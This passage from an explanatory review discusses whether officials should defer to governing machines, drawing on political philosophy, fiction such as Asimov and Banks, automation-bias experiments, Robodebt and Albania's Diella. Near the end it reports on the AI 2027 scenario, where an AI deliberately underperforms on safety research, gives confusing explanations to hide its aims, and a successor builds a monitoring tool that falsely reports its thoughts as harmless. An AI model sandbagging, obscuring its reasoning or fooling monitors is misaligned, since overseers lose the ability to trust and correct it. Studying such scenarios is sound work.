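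He considers several ways for people to keep the machine and still understand it, but doubts that any would be enough alone. Human reviewers would have to be experts, so citizens would be ruled by the people who can read algorithms instead of by the algorithms themselves. Even if drugs or implants raised everyone to the highest human intelligence, the most complex systems would still be too hard to understand. A personal program that explained the government's program would need explaining too. Each citizen would be in the position of Jason Dill in *Vulcan's Hammer*, who relied on one computer's advice about another.

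Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on outcomes as well as procedures, and the outcomes of these systems may be very good, so he doesn't conclude that people should dismantle them. An understaffed revenue office that uses algorithms to find tax evaders can raise money for more hospitals. A program might also be fairer than a prejudiced official, if its designers take care not to build the same prejudice into it. His argument is therefore a reason for officials to hesitate before obeying a machine, but other reasons can outweigh it.

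### Queen Oona and the sage

Bartek Chomanski (2022) replied in *Ethics and Information Technology* that if nobody comprehends a decision, that is a reason to think it has less legitimacy, and that a government has to justify using a system that makes such decisions. He thinks it too strong to say that these decisions have no legitimacy.

Part of Chomanski's paper makes Danaher's problem worse. He imagines a city that must consult the public before changing a law, and holds the meeting in a place reachable only by helicopter. Everyone may attend, but poor people can't afford the flight. Learning to understand an algorithm also takes time and money, and the people most affected by welfare and policing systems often have the least of both. So a government can't defend an algorithm just by saying that anyone could understand it in principle.

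He then turns to the people who make the decisions, and asks the reader to imagine standing trial before a Queen Oona. An ideal queen would weigh the evidence properly and give her true reasons. The real one is harsher when her polo team has unexpectedly lost, and she wants to please the nobles. Chomanski improves her in stages:

| Version | How she decides | Accuracy | Can she explain the verdict? |
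|---|---|---|---|
| Non-ideal queen | Alone | Lowest | She may give reasons, but perhaps not the real ones |
| Advisor | After hearing a sage who never explains herself | Higher | Only in part |
| Know-how | By an intuition that she has gained from experience | Higher still | Sometimes not |
| Defer | By following the sage whenever they disagree | The same as Know-how | Not when she defers |

He expects most people would welcome each change down to Know-how. Defer is as accurate as Know-how and no harder to understand, so they should welcome it too. By the same reasoning, an official may sometimes defer to a machine that nobody can understand.

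Chomanski supports the picture of the flawed queen with research on real judges. In one study, judges deciding on bail said they weighed many factors, such as the defendant's ties to the community, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. If the reasons people give are often not their real ones, then people lose less than it seems when a machine gives none. Voters already know little about how governments decide, so he suggests they may have little to lose.

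The reply works against anyone who compares real machines with ideal judges. But in his story, "trustworthy independent auditors" have established that the sage is more accurate than the queen. They can check this because a defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and the truth sometimes comes out later. Byerley has no such auditors, and the Machines run the whole Earth's economy, so there is no other economy to compare it with.

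If the sage leaves, the queen is also better off in Know-how than in Defer, because the skill is her own. In Defer she is back where she started, or worse off if she has stopped practising.

Even an insincere reason can be useful to a defendant. If a judge says she refused bail because he missed two hearings, his lawyer can show that he attended both. The judge may really have been copying the prosecutor, but she now has to find a better reason or change her mind.

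Chomanski's point about ignorant voters leaves out how few people need to understand a decision for everyone to benefit. If only one resident in a thousand looks into a plan to close the local hospital, a city of 200,000 still has 200 people who can warn the others, but nobody can do this when the plan comes from a machine that no one can understand.

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Mikhail Volkov (2025) raises a different objection to Danaher's argument. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the government's obligations. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the way that human rulers do, so critics of algocracy need new grounds. That may be right about a machine that rules by itself, but in most of these stories a human official signs the order, and he still has obligations. If he owes the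 people affected an explanation, he still owes it when he follows a machine that has no such obligation.

### Bad weather and kind masters

When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies that it never had one. She says humanity was always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war, and economic and social forces it didn't understand, and that the Machines at least understand these forces. If she is right, most of the objections so far are about losing a say that humanity never had.

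She is right that no government ever controlled the future, but governments did have some control. A government that couldn't prevent a drought could still decide whether to build a reservoir, and voters could throw it out if it didn't. The Machines take over that decision. People may be safer as a result, but they lose the limited control they had.

The republican tradition in philosophy gives another reason to treat the Machines differently from the weather. Its best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, holds that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may eat well and never be whipped, but everything he has depends on the master's mood. Pettit calls this domination. A drought may harm a farmer more than a master would, but it has no will, so the farmer doesn't have to please it.

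Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the idea to superintelligent computers. He begins with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that, if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. According to IEA-USP's *Why we Shouldn't Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*, a summary of a talk by Sparrow, he rejects this because a machine with the power to interfere in people's choices without reference to their interests dominates them, however benevolent it is.

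Asimov's Machines have a law against harming humanity, but a republican would point out that only the Machines can judge whether they have kept it. A constitution protects citizens from a president because courts can rule that he has broken it. If only he could read it, citizens would have to rely on his good character.

Calvin's list of old masters also includes war. Unlike the climate, wars and many economic disasters come from human decisions, so people were living under other people's power long before the Machines. This point supports her case better than the reply she gives. If the Machines have freed billions of people from generals and reckless employers, they may have reduced the total amount of domination, even though they now hold all that remains and, as she says, nobody can stop them.

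In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2025) disagrees with Sparrow and argues that domination by a friendly super-AI "might not be so bad". One can agree with him without giving up the republican definition of freedom, because freedom isn't the only good. A person might knowingly choose a kind master over a famine. But the choice depends on the master staying kind, which officials in these stories can't confirm.

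### The Culture

The Culture is probably the best fictional case for obedience, because it has answers to several of these objections. Iain M. Banks's essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) describes a civilisation of about thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Sentient computers called Minds run its starships and many of its Orbitals, artificial rings that can each house billions. Nobody is poor, and people live for 350 to 400 years. There are no laws, but if someone commits murder, a small robot follows them for life to stop them from killing again.

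In the Culture, anyone may call a vote on any issue, and every human or machine it affects may take part. Machines usually carry out the result. Humans, mostly taking turns, serve as liaison officers with no real executive power. Banks believed that a planned economy could be better than a market, but only if citizens took a "continual, intimate and decisive" part in setting its goals. In principle, then, people choose at least some of the aims and the Minds find the means, which is a much better answer to "Better at what?" than Calvin's.

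Humans matter less aboard ship. Banks gives them a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and says that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen to them. The critic David Pattie, quoted in Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, says of the humans in the novel *Excession* that the main plot is "played out over their heads by the Minds".

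Readers disagree about what kind of society this is. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels* (2017) describes the books as progressive and inspiring. The Anarchist Library's *A Few Notes On The Culture & Anarchism* describes a society without government, hostile to coercion, whose members are bound only by free association. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), the critic Alan Jacobs says that all power remains with the Minds. These last two descriptions can both be true. An anarchist who dislikes coercion can approve of the society because the Minds seldom force their own citizens to do anything, but a follower of Pettit can't, because nobody could stop the Minds if they did.

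Jacobs is also suspicious of what people in the Culture want. They speak Marain, a language that Minds invented to shape its speakers' thinking. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a robot notices that the hero, Gurgeh, changes after he has spent a long time speaking a foreign language. If the Minds can influence what people vote for, then winning a vote is weaker evidence that the Minds are serving them well. Every language and school shapes people to some extent, but rarely because a ruler much cleverer than they are designed it to. Gurgeh's experience suggests that the effect can wear off, so someone who doubted her own views could go abroad, speak another language for a long time, and see whether she still held them.

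Boris the Brave's *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025) is more hostile. It argues that the Minds can't or won't inspect one another for bad intentions in advance, and that the older ones keep control through physical strength and monitoring. The values of the founding Minds would then be fixed permanently. This is an inference about how such a society must work, and one episode in the Culture's history doesn't fit it well. When the Culture voted to fight the Idirans, a religious empire, a minority of ships and habitats declared themselves neutral and split off. Many never came back, and those that stayed away still have millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals.

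### Whether it is enough that people can leave

Individuals can leave the Culture too. Few seem to want to, though even one person in a million would be thirty million people. Those who leave lose the Culture's technology. Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, supervises their arrival elsewhere so that they don't have too great an advantage over the locals, and it keeps the option of interfering later. Someone may therefore stay because she trusts the Minds, or because she doesn't want to lose the Culture's medical care.

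The right to leave helps most in answering Estlund's question. If an adult knows how the Minds run things, could live elsewhere and decides to stay, the Minds have a better claim to authority over her than the Machines have over Byerley's factory owners. Asimov's Machines run the whole Earth's economy, so a person who disliked them would have nowhere on the planet to go.

A citizen who is free to leave has a remedy that doesn't depend on understanding the Minds' decisions, just as a customer can leave a bank without knowing how its computer works. This protects her against a ruler who treats her badly in ways she can see, but not against one who is waiting for a better moment, because she has no reason to leave until it is too late.

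To a republican, a servant who can resign is freer than a slave, so the right to leave reduces domination. How much depends on who guarantees that right. In the Culture the Minds guarantee it, and no court could make them honour it. A ship's Mind also controls the ship, so a human who wants to leave needs either a willing Mind or one of the few ships without one. But the galaxy contains a few dozen other major spacefaring civilisations, and some could presumably shelter a person the Minds wanted back.

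The freedom to leave the Culture doesn't protect people who never joined it. In the backstory to *Look to Windward* (2000), Contact studies the Chelgrians, a species with a strict caste system, decides that caste is holding them back, and secretly encourages a movement for equality. This leads to a civil war that kills billions, after which the Culture admits what it did. Jacobs infers that the Minds are good at managing people who speak their language and use their drugs, but much worse at predicting anyone else. If so, even the first premise holds only within the Culture.

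Calvin thought that a completely caste-ridden society might be best for humanity, and that the Machines would know. The Minds were sure enough that caste was bad to risk a war over it. An official who had resolved to obey the wiser machine would have to decide which was wiser, and he could hardly do that without deciding for himself whether caste was good.

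## How real officials treat advice from machines

People who argue about whether officials should obey a wiser machine assume that officials would. In the stories they usually do, even when they see evidence that something is wrong. In "All the Troubles of the World", Othman keeps acting on Multivac's figures although he sees the danger to Multivac grow each time he does.

Researchers have studied this behaviour in real people and call it automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. They have also found the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they should have taken. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child-protection staff, summarises earlier findings on the causes. People can rely on a machine too much when a task is complex, when time is short, or when they lack confidence in their own decisions.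 They rely on it less when they have to answer to others for what they decide.

By that account, fictional officials work in nearly ideal conditions for automation bias. Running a planet's economy is complex, and nobody can check the orders of a man like Jason Dill in *Vulcan's Hammer* or hold him to account. Even if real officials in an ordinary office turn out to be more sceptical, the stories could still be right about what would happen in Dill's job.

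### Teachers' contracts

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran the most direct test on public decisions, in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants had to decide about teachers' contracts using a prediction of how well the teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

In this design, automation bias means following the algorithm more often than a human expert when both give the same advice. The comparison matters because someone who sacks a good teacher on a computer's recommendation might have done the same on a consultant's.

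| Experiment | Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it matched an ethnic stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No evidence that they did | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No evidence that they did | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No evidence that they did | No evidence that they did |

Finding no evidence of an effect doesn't rule out a small one. If half of the 605 people in the first experiment saw each kind of advice, and about half of each group followed it, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 8 percentage points between the groups. The experiment could therefore have missed a real difference smaller than that. With 1,345 civil servants, the figure is about 5 points. The experiments are strong evidence that officials are not far more obedient to computers than to people, but they can't show that officials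 treat the two exactly alike.

These results also don't show that officials resist bad advice. The result would still have been "no automation bias" if most people had followed the algorithm and just as many had followed the expert. An official who obeys any confident adviser would therefore show no automation bias, but would still obey a governing machine.

In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

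In almost all of the stories, officials either obey the machine in everything or rebel against it. These participants instead took more of its advice when it agreed with a prejudice, which can do harm even if the machine is fair. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts failure for 100 teachers from the majority and 100 from a minority. If schools act on the predictions by dismissing 40 of the first group and 60 of the second, the minority loses 50% more jobs than the majority, and an expert who inspected only the algorithm would find no bias.

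The civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the second in both the participants' jobs and how recently the scandal had happened, so either could explain the result. Civil servants might also be more careful than other people about how they answer a survey on ethnic minorities.

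If the researchers are right, officials can learn to be wary of a machine after a public failure. They would struggle to learn this about Asimov's Machines, because nobody can identify the Machines' failures.

### Staff who overruled the score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* is useful because it studies officials at work, whereas participants in an experiment lose nothing by ignoring the computer. The officials answered calls to a child-abuse hotline in an American county and decided which reports to investigate. A program gave each case a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong.

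The staff changed their decisions once they had the program, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the case.

This is good evidence that officials can catch a machine's mistakes without understanding how it works. Akane Tsunemori does the same in *Psycho-Pass* when she aims a gun at a weeping hostage and sees that the score makes no sense. The evidence is weaker for Byerley, who has no independent way to tell how much steel would have been right.

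It also doesn't show that overruling the machine made decisions better overall. Suppose a program gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 90 are right. An official overrules 20 of them, including 8 of the 10 mistakes. The other 12 were right, so he ends with 86 correct decisions instead of 90. Overruling helps only when more than half of the recommendations he rejects are wrong, and that becomes harder to achieve as the machine gets more accurate.

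Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also discuss earlier studies in which people ignored an algorithm's advice. A government of such people would have trouble with a ruling machine for reasons the fiction rarely explores. The Society for Humanity in "The Evitable Conflict" disobeys on principle, but an official might disregard a good machine because he has done the job for thirty years and thinks he knows better.

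### Robodebt

Experiments last for minutes, but an official may work with a system for years. An Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In that time the government raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of roughly 4,000 dollars each.

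A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later investigated how this had happened. It held 303 hours of hearings and obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). As a result, much more is known about these officials than about most who work with computers.

A person's benefit depended on what he had earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme simply spread those earnings evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what he had reported. If the average was higher, the scheme treated the difference as evidence that he had claimed too much.

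Averaging works only for someone who earns the same all year. The table uses a simplified benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200 dollars. Both workers report their earnings honestly.

| | Steady worker | Seasonal worker |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Pattern | $1,000 in all 26 fortnights | $2,000 in 13 fortnights, nothing in the other 13 |
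| Benefit correctly received | 26 × $200 = $5,200 | 13 × $600 = $7,800 |
| Benefit due for those fortnights, by averaging | $5,200 | 13 × $200 = $2,600 |
| False debt | $0 | $5,200 |

The yearly total is the same for both, so no computer, however powerful, could have distinguished them using that figure alone, and someone had to look at the payslips.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax records started an enquiry, and staff could ask an employer for the pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with years-old payslips. If they couldn't, or never answered the letter, the government used their average income. A compliance officer who would have spotted a seasonal worker at once often had no part in the calculation.

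Some staff objected anyway. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that ministers ignored or dismissed concerns from public servants, victims, community organisations and lawyers for almost five years. The government that made this statement had a motive to blame its opponents, who had run the scheme. But the Royal Commission's recommendations also suggest that the agency did not listen well to its staff. They call for "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" on new programs, better ways for those staff to send criticism upwards, and some time in front-line jobs for senior managers. An inquiry would have little reason to recommend these things if the agency had been doing them well.

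### Who knew, and what kept it going

Government lawyers warned in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging in this way would not comply with the law, so ignorance doesn't explain the scheme. The inquiry's final report confirmed that the lawyers were right, and the financial regulator APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) summarises its findings that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income provisions of the Social Security Act. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that the Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that the scheme was illegal.

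Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears complaints against government decisions, found the fault independently. They rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling covered only one person's debt, so the department could give up that debt and keep using the method on everyone else.

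Some warnings also went no further than unpublished tribunal decisions and draft legal advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-level decisions on social security, so that lawyers with similar cases could find them. Unwelcome legal advice is easy to treat as if it had never been given while it is still a draft, and the commission also recommended that departments finish draft advice within three months or record why they hadn't.

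The scheme also promised the government large savings, and anyone who stopped it would have had to explain the lost savings. Holmes called the scheme's start rushed and found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality". Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reprints the passage.

Wiener wanted people to examine a machine before they let it decide their conduct. People in Australia did examine this one and found the fault, but none of them had the power to stop it until the Federal Court ruled against the scheme in late 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action, reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, and apologised. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

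The calculation in this case, dividing a year's earnings by 26, was simple enough for a schoolchild, so complexity does not explain why officials obeyed it. There is also no sign that ministers thought the computer wise. In Burrell's terms, the main obstacle to understanding was secrecy, because the government withheld its legal advice from the people it said owed money.

The officials who knew had reason to think the results were wrong and used them anyway, so they weren't really deferring to the machine either. Some recipients may have deferred, since a person who gets a letter based on tax records can easily start to doubt his memory of a job he had five years ago. If so, those recipients trusted a machine that some of its operators did not, which reverses the usual story.

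Automation still mattered, because it let the department invent debts without an official looking at each file. An official doing this by hand would have had to look at 400,000 files, and at some point he would probably have found a case that bothered him.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have them reviewed, and release the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit such systems. These remedies suit a simple rule that officials have hidden, but would do much less for a minister who had the full printout of a machine like Asimov's and still couldn't follow it.

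### Diella, a minister in Albania

In September 2025 the prime minister of Albania, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella, which means "sun", would join his cabinet as a minister. Diella appears on screen as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. It started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helps people obtain official documents.

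Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and make them "100%" free of corruption. Tenders have long been a source of scandal in Albania, and the European Union expects progress against corruption before the country can join. His case for the machine resembles the American president's in *Colossus*. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him saying that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals, which matters in "a country of cousins".

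A year later, Diella did not award tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* reported in September 2026 that the procurement project was still in development. In MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a government press release, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, also describes AI in public purchasing as a goal, with a target date of autumn the following year.

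| | Position |
|---|---|
| In use | Help with documents and services on e-Albania |
| Announced | Managing and awarding public tenders |
| Also announced | A second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement work |
| Unsettled | Who is legally responsible for what Diella does |

Nobody has yet had to overrule Diella on a contract, and it is unclear who would. When Rama appointed Diella, the government gave no details about human oversight or preventing manipulation, according to the Greek news story *Ράμα* (Reporter, 2025). ABC Color reports that a year later the government still had not named anyone as legally responsible, and that a case about Diella had reached the Constitutional Court.

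In Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, Rama has since promised that anyone with concerns will be able to follow the tender process and go through it by hand. This would be a much better safeguard than Byerley had, because a losing company can compare its own bid with the winner's. But Rama expects this to be "a phase in which the losers want to see everything with their own eyes", after which he hopes people will accept that the winners deserved to win. If he is right, people will stop checking once the record is good, and a later fault or fraud will get less scrutiny.

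Although a program can't accept a bribe, the people who write the conditions of each tender, enter the bids and maintain the software still can. They have much the same role as Henderson and Jablonsky, who handled Multivac's input and output. The state agency that developed Diella is under investigation over tenders it allegedly rigged, although 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by a network of reporters who cover organised crime, says the contract for Diella isn't among the suspect ones.

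Anila Bisha, the actress who provided Diella's face and voice, is suing the government for a million euros. She had agreed to appear as the assistant on e-Albania but says nobody asked her about appearing as a minister. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but agreed to hear the case, according to Ta Nea. Bisha says people in the street now call her Diella and think she is in the government.

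For now, Diella resembles Landru's projected image more than his computer, because it gives a kindly face to decisions made by ordinary officials. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), Rama told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that he had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. The first aim fits what the system does, but appointing a minister for whom nobody is legally responsible is an odd way to make the state more accountable.

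### What the stories get right

The evidence least supports the idea that officials defer to computers more than to people. The experiments did not detect the Dutch participants following an algorithm more than a human expert, and the hotline staff noticed wrong scores. Fiction seems to exaggerate how helpless people are when they have other evidence and permission to use it.

The stories portray institutions more accurately. Asimov's Henderson and Jablonsky kept quiet about Multivac because a critic would have lost his job. Robodebt likewise continued after people inside the Australian government knew what was wrong with it, though the pressure there came from a budget target rather than a war. In both cases the public saw a computer, and officials had their own reasons to keep it running.

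Diella supports the smaller point that a government may want people to think a machine makes decisions before it has one that can. Rama's announcement shows what he thought voters and the European Union would welcome, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Albanian officials would obey a machine.

The evidence has little bearing on the slow changes that ruin Forster's and Alfvén's societies. An experiment done in one sitting can't show whether people forget how to do a job after a program has done it for them for twenty years. The Dutch and American studies were also done before officials could ask a chatbot to argue for its advice, and a system that answers every objection fluently may be harder to overrule than a bare score.

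No study has tested deference to a system far more capable than its users in every field, because no such system exists. The Dutch participants could judge a teacher for themselves, and the hotline staff knew things about a family that the program did not. An experimenter could tell civil servants that a program had outperformed every human expert for fifty years, but they would have to take his word for it. Byerley, by contrast, had watched the Machines run the world's economy for years, and he credited them with ending war.

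## How the stories are used in debate about AI

No official has yet had to obey a machine as capable as Byerley's, so people who debate that situation usually take their examples from fiction. Some read the stories as warnings about technology, and others as depictions of human government. Recently, a few researchers have also used them to test real AI systems.

### Sorting the stories by theme

An early survey, Ascher's *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (1962), appeared in the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. Ascher found that few recent stories were about machines turning on their makers. More of them reminded readers that people remain responsible for decisions.

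Several of her examples concern government. In "2066: Election Day", a computer tests everyone who wants to be president and selects the best candidate, but a few men who know exactly how it works decide whom it selects. In "Sam Hall", the chief programmer of a totalitarian state's computer starts a revolution by entering data that blame rebel acts on a man who doesn't exist. In "Alicia Marches on Washington", a woman tries to return $86.16 that the tax service refunded her by mistake. The head of the service turns out to be a computer, because no human can understand the tax system any more, and it tells her that it doesn't make mistakes.

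Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics, also warned her readers in the computer business that a human's decision is "merely a last obvious step" once somebody has written the program and chosen which questions and facts count. She was answering the common claim that the computer only gathers and analyses information and a human still decides. In Alfvén's novel, published four years later, a company manager makes this kind of decision by picking the largest of three profit figures.

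Patricia Warrick's *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980) covered about 225 stories and novels from 1930 to 1977. She complained that much of the fiction written since the Second World War was hostile to computers and poorly informed about them, and she preferred stories in which people and machines develop together. Her complaint matters most when the plot depends on how the machine works, as in "The Evitable Conflict", where the Machines correct for disobedience. It matters less for stories about how a minister handles an order he can't understand, because writing those takes little knowledge of computing.

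The best-known recent survey is by Cave and Dihal (2019). In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, they drew on 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
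| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

"Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality" pairs each hope about AI with a fear and connects the two through control. It has no separate category for rule by machines, and stories about it fall under at least two of the pairs. Ching Hso-lin, the official in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" who calls his job largely a sinecure, belongs under ease and obsolescence. The government that built Colossus to defend itself against a rival belongs under dominance and uprising. Asimov's Machines never turn against humanity, and their officials are mostly content to have so little to do. Stories about losing control therefore include societies that gave it up willingly as well as those whose machines rebelled.

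### Metaphors and thought experiments

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who writes about science fiction, objects to treating such stories as evidence about technology. In "Artificial Intelligence in Fiction: Between Narratives and Metaphors" (2023), she argues that they are dramas written for a human audience, so their machines are more human and more independent than real ones. She thinks fictional AI works better as a metaphor for the human condition and for social and political problems. People who take it literally may worry about conscious robots while governments and companies use ordinary software to score, watch and discriminate against people.

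Robodebt, which needed only simple arithmetic, is a good example for her side.

Replacing the computer with a person helps show how far she is right about a particular story. "The Machine That Won the War" would work almost as well if Multivac were an astrologer whom the public adored, and Jason Dill could have kept a rebellion secret from a king. Both stories are mostly about human power. "The Evitable Conflict" would not work with a human adviser, because no human is the product of ten rounds of design, each done by the previous adviser.

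The usual reply to Hermann is that the stories are thought experiments, which don't have to be likely. Asimov's story is relevant to any proposal that a machine should protect humanity as a whole, because it describes how a machine could follow that rule and still ruin an innocent man. The point holds even if nobody ever builds such a machine.

This reply works for people who cite a story to show that something could happen, but Hermann's objection still applies to anyone who treats the story as a prediction. Whoever writes a thought experiment also chooses its result. Asimov decided which questions Byerley would forget to ask, so the story is no evidence of how often real heads of government would forget them.

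### Two scenarios from AI safety

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI now also write about officials and machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any machine seizing power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that states, economies and cultures serve people for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and these systems need people to function. Even a dictator needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so he can't ignore all of them. If AI did most of this work, that need would largely disappear, and people's deliberate influence would weaken. The paper compares such a state to one that lives on oil revenue and therefore depends less on its citizens' taxes and goodwill.

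In the milder version of their scenario, politicians still officially make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the law is. Oversight boards may survive, but their members may need more AI to review what the first systems did.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the month-by-month story of an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over its research. Staff are reluctant at first to defer to a system called Agent-3 on company strategy, but their doubts fade as its short-term decisions turn out well.

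*AI 2027* describes an AI, Agent-4, that secretly works against its developers. They start to suspect this when they add random noise to copies of it and some of its safety research improves. Noise normally makes a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been doing badly on purpose. A committee of company and government officials hears the evidence. In one of the two endings, it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

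| | What officials hand over | Why | What they can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Direction of the economy | They believe the Machines know best | Whether there is enough steel and work |
| *Colossus* | Nuclear missiles | A machine is fast and has no emotions | Almost nothing after the lock closes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Much of lawmaking, administration and policing | Rival states and firms gain by using AI | Some decisions, perhaps only with AI's help |
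| *AI 2027* | AI research and computer security, then political advice | A good short-term record, and fear of China | Short tasks with clear answers, and code they can read but not understand |

Competition matters much more in the two recent works. Byerley's officials follow the Machines because they trust them, but an official in a race might keep using a machine he distrusts, even if it doesn't coerce him, because a rival with a similar machine would otherwise overtake him.

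An audit is less useful if the people in charge can ignore its findings. In *AI 2027*, the committee hears from staff who can detect a fault, and a majority still decides to go ahead.

Agent-4 is harder to question than Asimov's Machine, which declined to explain the steel surplus. When people ask about its research, Agent-4 pretends that the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. Some of the research really is too complicated, so the staff can't easily tell when it is hiding something. Its successor, Agent-5, builds them a tool for reading its thoughts. The tool passes every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

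Senior American officials in *AI 2027* also become dependent faster than Alfvén's citizens, who take generations to forget how to live without computers. Within a few months, the officials feel that losing Agent-5 would be like losing both a laptop and a best friend.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that police and soldiers can refuse an order, which limits what a government can do. Inspector Shindo does this in *Psycho-Pass*. A government with armed machines would not need the cooperation of people like Shindo. The older fiction may understate this danger. Storytellers have a reason to keep such people in the plot, because readers want a character who has to choose.

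These comparisons are the reader's own. The review of earlier work in *Gradual Disempowerment* covers philosophy, economics, history, sociology and AI research, but no novels or stories. *AI 2027* refers to science fiction in general terms, for example when White House officials find that events resembling it keep happening, but its account of the months before the vote doesn't mention Asimov or Colossus. Either group of writers may know the older stories well, but a similar plot is poor evidence of borrowing, since anyone who imagines a capable machine and a worried official might come up with the same scene.

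### When a story is also a forecast

*AI 2027* is closer to fiction in form than most forecasts are. A 2025 column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, calls it "a detailed fictional scenario". But its writers say their goal is predictive accuracy, and they prepared with about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. They invite readers to check the result against events. "The Evitable Conflict" is set in 2052, so readers cannot sensibly check it that way until then.

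Detail makes such a story more useful in debate but less likely to come true as written. Eli Lifland, a co-writer of *AI 2027*, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more often true, but that working through specific possibilities is valuable even when each is unlikely. If a scenario contained ten independent developments, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all ten would be only about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). A reader can reject the scenario as a whole and still find a particular step, such as the 6–4 vote, believable.

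*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and criticizes such accounts for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. The older fiction is useful here because it includes the case this assumption leaves out. In Forster's and Alfvén's stories, people also lose control gradually, but then the machines fail and hardly anyone is left who can repair them.

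### A test made from remembered stories

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used science fiction to test a language model. They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. For each work, the model described the decisions the machine made and generated better and worse alternatives. It also wrote rules that would have prevented the bad decisions. The benchmark has 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, based on 824 films, series, novels and scientific books.

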